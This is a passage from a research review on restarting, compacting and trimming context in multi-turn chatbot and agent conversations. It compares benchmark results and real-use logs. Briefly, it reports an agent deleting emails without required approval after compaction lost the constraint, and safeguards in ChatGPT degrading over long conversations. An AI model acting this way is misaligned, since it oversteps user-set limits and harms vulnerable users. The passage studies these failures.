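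How much the entropy signal adds is also uncertain. Khalid and colleagues compared entropy-triggered restarts with random restarts and with restarts after every five pieces, using Llama on 50 questions per task. On actions, entropy-triggered restarts raised the score by 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for fixed restarts and 4.5 for random ones, even though they were the least frequent. On database queries, they raised the score by 40 points, compared with 26 for fixed restarts, but there were 96 entropy-triggered restarts and only 44 fixed ones, so the number of restarts could explain the difference.

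### Reciting the evidence first

Restarts can also help with a single long input. Du and colleagues had the model recite the relevant part of a long text, then put the recited text and the question into a new, short prompt. They compare this to opening a new chat. The table shows Mistral-7B's percentage of correct answers on the school maths problems padded with essays.

| Tokens of filler | 0 | 3,750 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 26,250 |
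|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 70.6 | 49.3 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 35.5 |
| Recite, then solve | 76.2 | 71.4 | 66.7 | 69.1 | 66.7 |

At the longest length, reciting first raised the score by 31.2 points. It also raised the score by 5.6 points when there was no filler to remove, so part of the gain doesn't come from shortening the input. But as the filler grew, the score fell by 35 points without recitation and by only 9.5 with it.

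The remaining loss may come from inaccurate recitations. In the earlier experiment on the same kind of problem, Mistral's share of perfect recitations fell by about a ninth with 30,000 tokens of filler, and its score with recitation fell by about an eighth at 26,250 tokens. The similar drops only suggest a link, because the two tests differ in length and a recitation can contain an error that doesn't affect the answer.

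GPT-4o gained much less on two question-answering tasks from RULER, where the answer is in a collection of documents. On the harder task, which can require several documents, the gain was largest at 32,000 tokens, from 68.4% to 72.4%. The gain was 2.0 points at 4,000 tokens and 2.2 at 128,000, so reciting first raised the scores but did not slow their decline as the input grew. On the easier task, GPT-4o gained 1.8 points at 4,000 tokens and nothing at 128,000.

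This difference makes sense because the model still has to find the evidence in the long text before it can recite it. In the maths test, the evidence was one block at the start of the prompt, and the model mainly had to copy it. On RULER, the model has to decide which documents matter, and any it misses won't appear in the short prompt. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs accurate retrieval. They left the open models out of the RULER results because failed recitations lowered those models' scores below what they got by answering directly.

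### What a restart can lose

The trials so far favour restarts because the user's messages contain the whole task, which isn't true of many real conversations. A request to sharpen the second sentence makes no sense without the model's draft. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* gives the example of a phone-support agent that has already told the customer to restart the phone. If a program deletes the agent's messages, the agent recommends the same step again.

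The paper measured this loss on tau2-bench, a test in which a model uses software tools to help telecom customers. The results of those tools appear only in the model's side of the transcript, and every model scored 0% when that side was deleted.

The paper's own method is meant to keep what the next step needs. A separate model, the analyser, first reads only the user's messages and writes a full specification of the task. It then reads the whole conversation and notes which parts of the assistant's work fit the specification. If it finds a serious problem, the program replaces the conversation with the specification, the work that passed the check and the user's latest message. On tau2-bench, a cautious version that restarts at most three times scored 7 to 12 points below continuing the conversation. With only three runs, that difference could be chance, but no version of the method beat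 continuing. The researchers also inserted correct facts into the assistant's messages as a test, and most of them were missing after a restart.

A list of requirements also tends to leave out the options that the user rejected and the reasons why. Without them, a new chat may suggest the same options again. But including them can lower accuracy, as a rejected proposal did in the tests on changes of mind, even within a single complete prompt. Unstated preferences are even harder to carry over, such as those a user showed by picking the plainer of two drafts or by no longer objecting once the paragraphs got shorter.

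The model that writes the consolidated prompt can introduce errors. Khalid and colleagues warn that repeated rewriting can lose details, and found that Llama-3.1-8B struggled to rewrite prompts containing whole tables. Its score for captioning tables fell from 13.3 to 12.3 with restarts.

A wrong guess can also pass from the old chat into the new prompt. When the analyser could see the assistant's messages while writing its specification, accuracy on the maths and code tasks fell below that of simply continuing. Telling it to use only what the user had stated did not solve the problem. Laban and colleagues suggest that when a chat has gone wrong, users can ask the model to consolidate everything they have said and take its answer to a new chat. This result is a reason for caution, because that model has just read all its own mistakes. The damage isn't inevitable, since the mediator of Liu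 and colleagues also reads the assistant's messages and still recovered more than half of the loss. Users can avoid the problem by copying their own messages into the new prompt and adding any draft or result they want to keep. If they ask the model for the summary instead, they should check it against what they wrote.

### Restarts in less scripted conversations

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* also tested restarts in conversations that weren't made by splitting a complete request into pieces. In one test, a simulated user worked through 40 hard maths and programming problems with GPT-5.4 and asked natural follow-up questions. The model solved 55.0% of the problems with the full history, 60.0% with its own messages deleted and 62.5% with the paper's restart, a difference of only three problems between the lowest and highest scores. Across the models tested,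 restarting changed the score by between −0.1 and +7.5 points, so a benefit that is clear in split conversations may be small or uncertain in more natural ones.

The paper's most realistic test uses WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Models wrote the next reply in these conversations once with the full history, once without the assistant's messages and once after the paper's method had edited the context. GPT-5-mini compared the replies in pairs and preferred those written with the paper's method in every configuration of the main test.

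That result is weakened by the fact that the preference depended on which model judged the replies. GPT-5-mini was both a judge and the analyser for several of the models, so it may have been biased towards replies based on its own analysis of the request. The people who started these conversations never saw the new replies. A trial with real users would have to let them choose when to restart, and measure whether they finished the task and how long it took, including the time spent writing the new prompt.

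## Trials of summarising the context and continuing

A consolidated restart usually depends on the user noticing that something has gone wrong, while compaction runs automatically when the context gets long. Compaction is most common in agents, which are programs that let a language model work on a task in many steps by running commands or reading files. The summary therefore has to cover the model's work as well as the user's requirements.

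The software starts compaction when the token count passes a threshold. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction*, a page from the documentation for its testing software, gives a default of 90% of the context window. Anthropic lets developers choose any threshold of 50,000 tokens or more. The software then sends the conversation to a model with instructions to summarise it. According to AWS's *Compaction*, developers who use Claude through Amazon can replace the standard instructions with their own.

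The software may keep some text word for word, such as the original task or the last few messages, and the model then continues from this text and the summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends one of its modes for applications that must keep recent turns. In OpenAI's version, the summary is an encrypted item that people can't read, so users can't check what it leaves out. OpenAI's *Compaction* tells developers that they can drop everything before the latest summary.

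Suppose a user asks an agent to delete all customer accounts that have been inactive for two years, except those of hospitals. The agent finds duplicate accounts and suspects that a faulty import in March caused them, but doesn't check. A summary of its context might then read: "Deleting accounts inactive for two years. Duplicates come from the March import." This summary omits the exception and states a guess as fact. The agent could delete the hospitals' accounts, and nothing in its context would show that this is wrong.

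### What a short summary can hold

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes compaction as a game. Alice, who represents the model that writes the summary, sees the whole conversation and sends Bob one message of limited length. Bob, who represents the model that continues from the summary, then receives a question and must answer it from the message alone.

Their main theorem is that, for any set of possible questions and any permitted error rate, the shortest sufficient summary is exactly as long as the shortest sufficient message from Alice. The proof is simple because both problems consist of the same two functions, one that turns a conversation into a message and one that turns a message and a question into an answer. The theorem is useful because mathematicians have already worked out the length of Alice's message for many kinds of questions.

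How much information a summary must keep depends on what the user will ask. For example, an agent might toss a coin 100 times and summarise the results (adapted from Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, *You don't need long context*, 2026). If the user will ask only how many tosses came up heads, there are 101 possible answers, so seven bits are enough. If the user may ask about any single toss, the summary has to distinguish all 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, which takes 100 bits. With a shorter summary, at least two sequences would share the same summary, and the agent would answer wrongly for one of them when asked about a toss where they differ. *KVMem* (2026) makes the same argument for agents' histories in general.

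A short summary can be enough when the remaining work depends on a few facts and the model can identify them, but not when a later question may concern any of many unrelated details.

The theorem covers a single compaction and assumes that whoever chooses the question hasn't seen the summary. Further compactions can only lose more information, so a summary length that is too short for one compaction is also too short for a whole session of them. The theorem also gives only the minimum number of bits that any model would need. A real model may need more if it can't write or read such an efficient summary.

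Tirmazi and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.8 and a list of 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens long. They told Anthropic's compaction service that all later questions would be about whether a given address was on the list. For such questions, a summary that never misses a listed address and wrongly accepts a fraction ε of the others needs at least

$$N \log_2 \frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

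bits for *N* addresses, or about 100,000 bits if ε is 1%. Claude's summaries had only about 14,000 bits, or 1,800 characters, and mostly described the kinds of address on the list. In three runs, Claude then answered 51%, 54% and 56% of 200 questions wrongly, no better than guessing. With the full list in its context, it got 2% wrong.

A Bloom filter, a data structure designed for such questions, would have been wrong about a third of the time at the same size. The instructions set no limit on the summary's length, so Claude did worse than the theory makes unavoidable. But few users need an agent to remember 15,000 unrelated addresses, and Tirmazi and colleagues present the test as one example rather than a general measure of compaction.

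### Frequent compaction

Compaction does much less harm on tasks with a fixed goal. Belcak and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six sets of multi-step tasks, including fixing software, answering questions from several Wikipedia articles and serving simulated customers. Whenever the conversation passed a threshold, the model wrote a summary, and the program started a new conversation with the original task and that summary.

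The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, with the average number of compactions per task.

| Threshold | Opus 4.5, solved | Compactions | GPT-5.6 Sol, solved | Compactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compaction | 70.0% | 0 | 84.4% | 0 |
| 36,000 tokens | 73.6% | 0.3 | 88.8% | 0.4 |
| 24,000 | 72.0% | 0.8 | 85.0% | 0.9 |
| 18,000 | 74.8% | 1.0 | 85.0% | 1.5 |
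| 12,000 | 68.8% | 2.1 | 84.6% | 3.0 |

Across all six collections and every threshold, compaction changed Opus's score by between −3.7 and +5.6 points and GPT's by between −3.3 and +4.4. The increases may be partly chance, since GPT's largest gain came at the highest threshold in the table, where at least 60% of its tasks finished without any compaction.

Most of these tasks were also fairly short. Without compaction, half of GPT's SWE-bench conversations never exceeded 18,000 tokens. The results therefore apply mainly to one or a few compactions, although some tasks went through dozens. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) extends these results to longer contexts by testing two models with million-token windows. It found no meaningful change in performance as the compaction threshold varied between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens.

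The exception was the Wikipedia questions, where compaction lowered both models' scores at every threshold, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. These questions require facts from as many as 15 articles, and when the model writes a summary, it may not yet be clear which facts from the earlier articles it will need.

In the most extreme test, the model took one action, observed the result, updated its summary and started again in a new context. In half of the tasks, the context never exceeded about 9,000 tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus solved 70.2% of the problems this way and GPT solved 82.4%, close to their scores without compaction. On 89 command-line tasks, Opus rose from 47.2% to 51.8%, and GPT fell by three tasks, from 87.6% to 84.3%.

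Summarising worked less well for weaker models. With a compaction threshold of 12,000 tokens, all five open models that Belcak and colleagues tested scored lower on SWE-bench Verified. Four lost between 3.6 and 13.4 points. The fifth, Qwen 3 Coder Next, fell from 53.0% to 3.6%, mostly because its long replies left little room for work between compactions.

Belcak and colleagues also tested long documents, which they stored as files for the model to search. Accuracy ranged from nearly the same as when the model received the whole text to 40 points higher. But the typical run had almost no compactions, so this result mostly shows the benefit of reading selectively. Some inputs were also longer than Opus's window of 200,000 tokens, which put the whole-text method at a disadvantage.

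They argue against long contexts partly because of cost. On the three open models they measured, generating a token with a 256,000-token window cost 3.6 to 7 times as much as with a 16,000-token window. They estimate that compaction would cut the cost of running the six collections of tasks by a factor of 2.2 to 8.8, but this assumes providers would lower their prices for shorter windows. At current prices, the tightest setting on SWE-bench Verified reduced the bill for Opus from $420 to $313 but raised GPT's from $168 to $203, because GPT read more new text and wrote more.

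The best summaries in these trials contained the task almost word for word, what the agent was doing and planned to do next, and a list of requirements for finishing, rather than a balanced account of what had happened. This works well when the goal is fixed from the start, but Belcak and colleagues point out that a person who steers the work may later ask for something that there seemed no reason to include in the summary.

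### What disappears over repeated rounds

Task scores can stay high while a summary loses rules about how to do the task. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tracked three such rules through repeated compactions. On average, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

The loss must slow down after the first compaction, to an average of about 7% per round, because losing a third of the remaining rules every time would leave almost none after ten. Presumably a model copies a rule fairly reliably once it is in a short summary, and the main risk is that the model leaves the rule out when it first summarises a long conversation. Some rules may also be easier to preserve than others.

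*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) found greater losses. It tested "side constraints", which govern how an agent should work but aren't part of the goal. In one example, a user asks an agent to continue after compaction, and the agent deletes ten emails without the required approval. When the researchers combined naturally occurring constraints with records of coding agents' work, at most 28.6% of the constraints survived compaction. They also tested a program that extracted the constraints and stored them apart from the summary. In three controlled scenarios, it kept over 90% of the constraints, and the agents then followed them 93% to 96% of the time.

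This can explain why compaction looks harmless in one study and harmful in another. A test that checks only whether the software works will not detect that the agent broke a rule while fixing it.

### Training a model to write summaries

Training can also improve summaries. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, Cao and Xie (2026) hypothesise that a model reasons better in a short context than in a long one, even when the extra text is only its own earlier output. If so, its behaviour in short contexts can serve as the training target. A good summary would make the model continue as it would have from the full text, before that text grew long enough to impair its reasoning.

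The researchers tested the hypothesis by giving a 1.5-billion-parameter model 64 separate multiplications in one prompt. In five of the six conditions, they cut its reasoning every 2,048 tokens and replaced it with at most 256 tokens. They counted unanswered problems as wrong.

| What the model continued from | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Everything it had written | 46.9% |
| The last 256 tokens | 74.0% |
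| The first 100 and last 156 tokens | 70.7% |
| An untrained model's summary and the last 128 tokens | 72.9% |
| A trained model's summary and the last 128 tokens | 82.2% |
| An exact statement of its progress and the last 128 tokens | 87.5% |

Cutting the context produced most of the gain, since even copying the last 256 tokens added 27 points. With its full reasoning in the context, the model got fewer than 5% of the last problems right, although they were no harder than the first. This was partly because it often failed to reach them. But in a related run, it answered the last seven problems in about half of its attempts, after about 11,000 tokens, and only 7% of those answers were correct. This supports the hypothesis for one very small model.

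To train the summariser, Cao and Xie let the reasoning model write 4,096 tokens on a problem and then sampled several continuations. For each token *y_i* of a continuation, they compared how likely the model was to write it after the summary and after the full text:

$$\Delta_i = \log \pi(y_i \mid s, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid a, y_{<i})$$

Here π is the reasoning model's probability, *a* is the full text, *s* is the summary followed by the last 128 tokens, and *y*_{<*i*} is the continuation so far. A negative value means the summary lacks something that helps predict the continuation. The training penalises negative values, and does so more heavily where the most recent text alone predicts the continuation badly. Without this weighting, the summariser would learn just to copy the end of the text. The training requires no correct answers and leaves the reasoning model unchanged.

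The next table gives accuracy with a budget of 32,000 reasoning tokens. In the "mostly recent text" column, the model kept its first 100 tokens and a longer stretch of its latest reasoning, but no summary.

| Task | No compaction | Mostly recent text | Untrained summaries | Trained summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths, 1.5B model | 16.1 | 17.3 | 17.8 | 19.0 |
| Competition maths, 4B model | 40.4 | 44.6 | 45.0 | 46.5 |
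| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 48.1 | 52.2 | 51.5 | 54.6 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 37.5 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 41.6 |
| Futoshiki (number grids) | 45.2 | 45.9 | 34.2 | 46.1 |

Trained summaries did best in every row, but on maths they were only 1.2 to 1.5 points better than untrained ones. With a budget of 128,000 tokens, this advantage disappeared for the 4B model, perhaps because it had enough tokens to work out again what the untrained summaries had left out. On Futoshiki, untrained summaries hurt performance more than a long context did, and training removed that harm.

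Cao and Xie also compared the summaries with the original reasoning. On Futoshiki, the summaries kept 33% of the facts in that reasoning before training and 57% after. In the 4B model's maths summaries, training reduced the share of items that were invented or contradicted the original reasoning from 29.5% to 6.8%.

### Deleting text and keeping notes

Deleting old material is simpler than summarising it and can't introduce new errors. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that clears old tool results, such as the contents of files, once the context passes a threshold. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) tested a similar method, which hides old results but keeps the agent's reasoning and actions, and found it as efficient as having a model write summaries. An agent can usually open a file again, but its reasons for a decision may exist only in the conversation.

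In theory, a summary never needs more space than deletion, because it can consist of the same pieces that deletion would keep. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that it sometimes needs less. For example, a summary can use one bit per item to record which of 1,024 known items occurred, for a total of 1,024 bits. A method that can only keep or drop whole items, at ten bits each, needs up to 10,240 bits.

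Deletion doesn't always save money either. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) cites a measurement in which removing 38% of the tokens in tool results coincided with a 6.8% higher bill. Agents may have to fetch deleted results again. Providers also charge less for input that begins with the same text as an earlier request, and deleting text near the start can cancel that discount.

*FRONTALK* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) includes a small test of website building that also involved cutting text instead of summarising it. Claude Sonnet 4 built websites from requests spread over ten turns. On 12 conversations with 426 checks, it passed 42.0% of the checks with a limit of 30,000 tokens, 44.6% with 20,000 and 47.8% with 10,000. With all the requests in a single prompt, it passed 76.1%. The paper's text describes the limit as applying to the context window, but its results table describes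 it as applying to the model's output, so the cause of the small gain is uncertain. With only 12 conversations, the gain could also be chance. If a shorter context did help, it recovered less than a fifth of the gap. The models tested in *FRONTALK* often overwrote features they had built in earlier turns, even when they handled long contexts well.

Notes stored outside the context can preserve details that a short summary has no room for. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) had Claude compress 2,000 facts about medicines into about 3,000 characters, then asked it about 20 of them. Claude answered 40% correctly and reported the rest as lost, while a separate database returned all 20. The 40% is surprisingly high, since keeping that share of the 2,000 facts would mean fitting 800 into the summary at fewer than four characters each. The sample is tiny, and Claude may have already known or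 guessed some of the answers.

Storing text outside the context doesn't protect against errors the model makes when writing it. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) warns that a mistaken note becomes permanent, and that an archive of summaries can't restore the original messages. Cao and Xie saw an error spread this way when a model carried notes from one attempt at a Futoshiki puzzle to the next. The model wrongly concluded that the puzzle had no solution, and later attempts repeated the conclusion.

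Saving the complete conversation to a file avoids this problem, and Belcak and colleagues suggest it for cases like the coin tosses. But in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, agents with such a file did not consistently do better than agents with an ordinary summary. The tasks may rarely have needed the lost details. An agent also has to realise that something is missing before it searches the file, and a summary that omits the exception for hospitals gives it no reason to search.

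## Records of real use

In nearly all of these trials, researchers chose the tasks and decided when to cut the context. Records of real conversations can show whether people have the same problems when they use a chatbot for their own purposes. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) describes WildChat as the largest public collection of such conversations. It contains about a million transcripts from 2023 and 2024. The users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations without identifying details.

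### How often people leave out details

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, took a random sample of 600 English prompts from OpenAssistant, another public collection, and had a language model judge how complete they were. More than 23% left out something that a good answer would depend on. One person asked for places to park near 72nd Street, and another wrote that a friend barely talked to them any more and they didn't know why. GPT-4 was far more likely to answer directly than to ask a question, however complete the prompt was.

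Volunteers wrote the OpenAssistant prompts to help build a training set, so the prompts may differ from what people type when they need something. Many of the volunteers had experience with prompting, so Herlihy and colleagues suspect that novices leave out details more often.

A missing detail leads to a split conversation only if the user supplies it later. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorted the user messages in WildChat conversations that had more than one turn. Of these messages, 27.1% were opening requests, 40.4% were new requests, 26.5% were further attempts at an earlier request with some feedback, and 4.8% were further attempts without feedback. These conversations therefore averaged 3.7 user messages, about one of which was a further attempt. Some of the feedback must have corrected bad replies to complete requests, so the share of messages that added a missing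 detail is probably well below 26.5%.

Many real conversations differ from the simulated ones. Potts and Sudhof studied a sample of 100,000 English WildChat conversations and found that 63% had only one user message. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found that 36.4% of the later messages in longer conversations made sense without the earlier ones.

Newer logs aren't necessarily better. According to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), the number of WildChat conversations spikes after September 2024, largely because of templated messages that appear to be sent by programs. Filtering out the obvious ones reduces the spikes by more than half but leaves an abnormal number of users, so the paper excludes all conversations after that month.

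### An audit of a Chinese chatbot

*Hy-MultiTurn*, by researchers at Tencent and Peking University, is based on failures in a widely used Chinese chatbot. Reviewers read anonymized logs of conversations that had gone wrong and grouped the recurring causes into six mechanisms. The table lists the mechanisms from most to least common in a later audit, with examples from conversations that the researchers wrote to test them.

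| Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|
| Precise execution | A recipe has to follow dozens of rules. The user adds sesame oil but still wants ten ingredients, so the model has to remove one and recalculate the nutrition figures. |
| Reference resolution | "Does it still go that way?" refers to a type of customer request from a dozen turns earlier, not to the one just mentioned. |
| Action suppression | A manager wants a list of medicine batches to quarantine, but none of the agreed conditions for a quarantine has occurred. |
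| Constraint memory | The user mentions cat hair on the couch and, more than 40 turns later, asks for flowers such as lilies, which are toxic to cats. |
| Constraint synthesis | A monthly price changes from 99 to 79, then to 129 and back to 99. The final plan has to use 99. |
| Object localisation | The user asks about a few of ten plants, including any bamboo or ficus that isn't by the pantry. |

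For the audit, the researchers drew 2,000 other conversations with at least four user messages from a pool that a filter had flagged as likely to contain problems. They labelled 1,875 of them with the help of a language model, recording only the most serious failure in each. They found a substantive problem in 1,354 of the labelled conversations, or 72.2%. This rate doesn't measure how often the chatbot fails in general, because the filter had removed most of the conversations that went well.

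Of the 1,354 problems, 643 (47.5%) fit one of the six mechanisms. The other 711 were mostly invented claims, failed tools, missing or truncated answers, lack of knowledge in a field, and problems with safety or refusals. The six mechanisms may have occurred more often, since a forgotten requirement wasn't counted if the same conversation contained a worse error.

Some of these mechanisms resemble the failures found in the laboratory. Using an outdated price is like using a proposal that the user has rejected, and writing the quarantine list too soon is like answering before the user has given all the details. So similar failures happen in real use, but the audit can't show that the conversation caused them, because a model might also break one of several dozen formatting rules when it gets them all in a single prompt. *Hy-MultiTurn* calls raw logs "entangled in cause", which is why its test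 uses 209 artificial conversations of 12 to 76 turns. GPT-5.5 did best of the 22 model configurations tested, meeting every requirement in 41.1% of its replies. The researchers had chosen the tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty, so this figure doesn't measure how often models succeed in ordinary use either.

In a side experiment, removing the model's earlier replies helped it keep track of values that had changed, while keeping them helped it remember requirements the user had mentioned only in passing. Starting a new chat may therefore fix one of these failures and make the other more likely.

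### What developers have said

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group of testers in February 2023. About a week later, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into unhelpful replies or an unintended tone. The company suspected that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering and that the model sometimes imitated the user's tone, but it gave no figures for either.

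On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day. It explained that the vast majority found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. These figures show that the limit would affect few people, but they don't measure whether replies got worse after five turns. In its next post, Microsoft wrote that it had acted on "a handful of cases" and that its internal tests wouldn't typically include such long sessions. By then users were asking for longer chats, and on 21 February the company raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, as Comeau (2023) reported in *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*.

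OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a different problem, in which parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly refer someone to a crisis hotline when they first mention suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it had learned this over time, but it published no data.

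Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put the reliability of its latest models at over 95% on a new set of long conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to cause failures, and warns that error rates on such tests don't represent average use. It also estimated that recent changes had reduced unwanted replies on these subjects by 65%, but didn't break this down by conversation length. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further updates to help the model notice risks that emerge gradually.

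None of this shows how often ChatGPT gives a wrong answer to an ordinary question late in a conversation. ChatGPT also suggests breaks during long sessions, but OpenAI presents these as a way to help people control their time, not to get better answers. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code lets users clear or summarise the history, so they decide when a conversation has gone on too long. Laban and colleagues advise starting again when a chat goes wrong, but they base this advice on simulations.

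### Why logs can mislead in both directions

People still in a conversation at turn ten aren't a random sample of those who started one, so simply comparing early and late replies in the logs may not isolate the effect of length.

Suppose half of all requests are easy and half are hard. The model has an 80% chance of satisfying an easy request and a 20% chance of satisfying a hard one, no matter how long the conversation has lasted. The table shows how 1,000 conversations would go in two cases. In the first, people keep trying until they are satisfied, then leave. In the second, they make another request of the same difficulty after each good reply and leave after the first bad one.

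| Turn | Conversations left | Good replies if satisfied people leave | Good replies if dissatisfied people leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 500 | 32% | 68% |
| 3 | 340 | 24% | 76% |
| 4 | 260 | 21% | 79% |

The model is equally good at every turn in both cases, but it appears to get much worse in one and much better in the other. Real logs contain both kinds of users in unknown proportions, so a trend across turns could be due entirely to which users continue the conversation.

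Potts and Sudhof tried to measure how many dissatisfied people leave without complaining. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label their 100,000 conversations, and it found some kind of failure in 62,557. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The most common pattern was "the walkaway", in which the conversation ends abruptly.

The 79% partly reflects conversations with only one user message, where the user had no chance to complain about the reply. Among conversations with more than one user message, the share drops to 50%. The labels are also uncertain. Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of them when both worked from the same short report on each conversation, but on only 86% when they read the conversations themselves. Satisfied users also often leave without comment, so an abrupt ending is weak evidence of failure. Still, a company that counts only complaints probably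 misses many failures.

Test sets made from real conversations have a related problem. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on 238 threads of questions from real patients. All the threads had at least three questions, but only 109 had a fourth, 61 a fifth and 40 a sixth. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 within the next two questions. These averages cover the same threads, so a change in the sample can't explain the drop, but the follow-up questions may have been harder. From the fourth question on, the set of threads also changes.

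### Replaying real conversations

The fairest comparison would give the model the same request with and without the long conversation, but logs usually contain only one version. Huang and colleagues did find people in WildChat who abandoned a conversation and opened a new one. But those people chose to restart, and they may have worded the request better the second time.

Huang and colleagues replayed logged conversations from WildChat and ShareLM. Four models, including GPT-5.2, wrote the next reply with the full history and with several shorter versions, and GPT-5 judged which reply was better.

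Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary worked best, and was often better than keeping the full history. It also made the models' replies about 25% shorter. Keeping only the latest exchange was often as good as keeping everything. Quality fell slightly when the researchers removed all the replies but kept the user's messages, and fell a lot when they removed the whole history.

The model's earlier replies caused some errors. In one conversation, the user asked for code that used a data-analysis method called UMAP, then asked to use another method, t-SNE, instead. The model carried over a setting from its UMAP code that caused a bug, but it wrote the t-SNE version correctly when the UMAP code was not in the context.

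On average, though, old replies seem to do much less harm in ordinary conversations than in split requests. Deleting them greatly raised accuracy on the difficult split coding tasks in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, but slightly lowered quality in the replays of logged conversations. Those replays kept the original chatbots' replies in the history. When the models' own replies were used instead, deleting them often made no clear difference.

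Replays avoid the selection problem because every version starts from the same conversation. But another model judged the new replies, and the original users never saw them, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a better reply would have helped anyone finish a task.

### A randomised comparison

A company that runs a chatbot could find this out by randomizing whether users are offered a consolidated restart each time they retry a request. Hard tasks and impatient people would then be about equally common in the groups with and without the offer.

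The company would have to compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, including the people who turned it down. Those who accept may have the worst conversations or the most patience, so comparing them with everyone else would bring the selection problem back. If the offer makes no difference to people who decline it, the effect on those who accept is

$$\frac{S_{\text{offer}} - S_{\text{no offer}}}{\text{share who accept}}$$

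where *S* is the success rate of each group. For example, if 64% succeed with the offer and 60% without it, and a fifth of the people accept, the restart raises their chance of success by 20 percentage points. With about 2,300 conversations in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting that four-point difference. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, according to a study that Potts and Sudhof cite, so a large company could collect enough data quickly.

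Success would be harder to measure, since many people leave without complaining. The company would have to ask a random sample in each group whether they had finished their task, or run automatic tests on any code. It should also count the time people spend checking the new prompt.

A third group could stay in the old chat and get the same consolidated prompt there as the next message. If people did better with the new chat, the old transcript must have hurt the results, through either its length or the wrong guesses in it.
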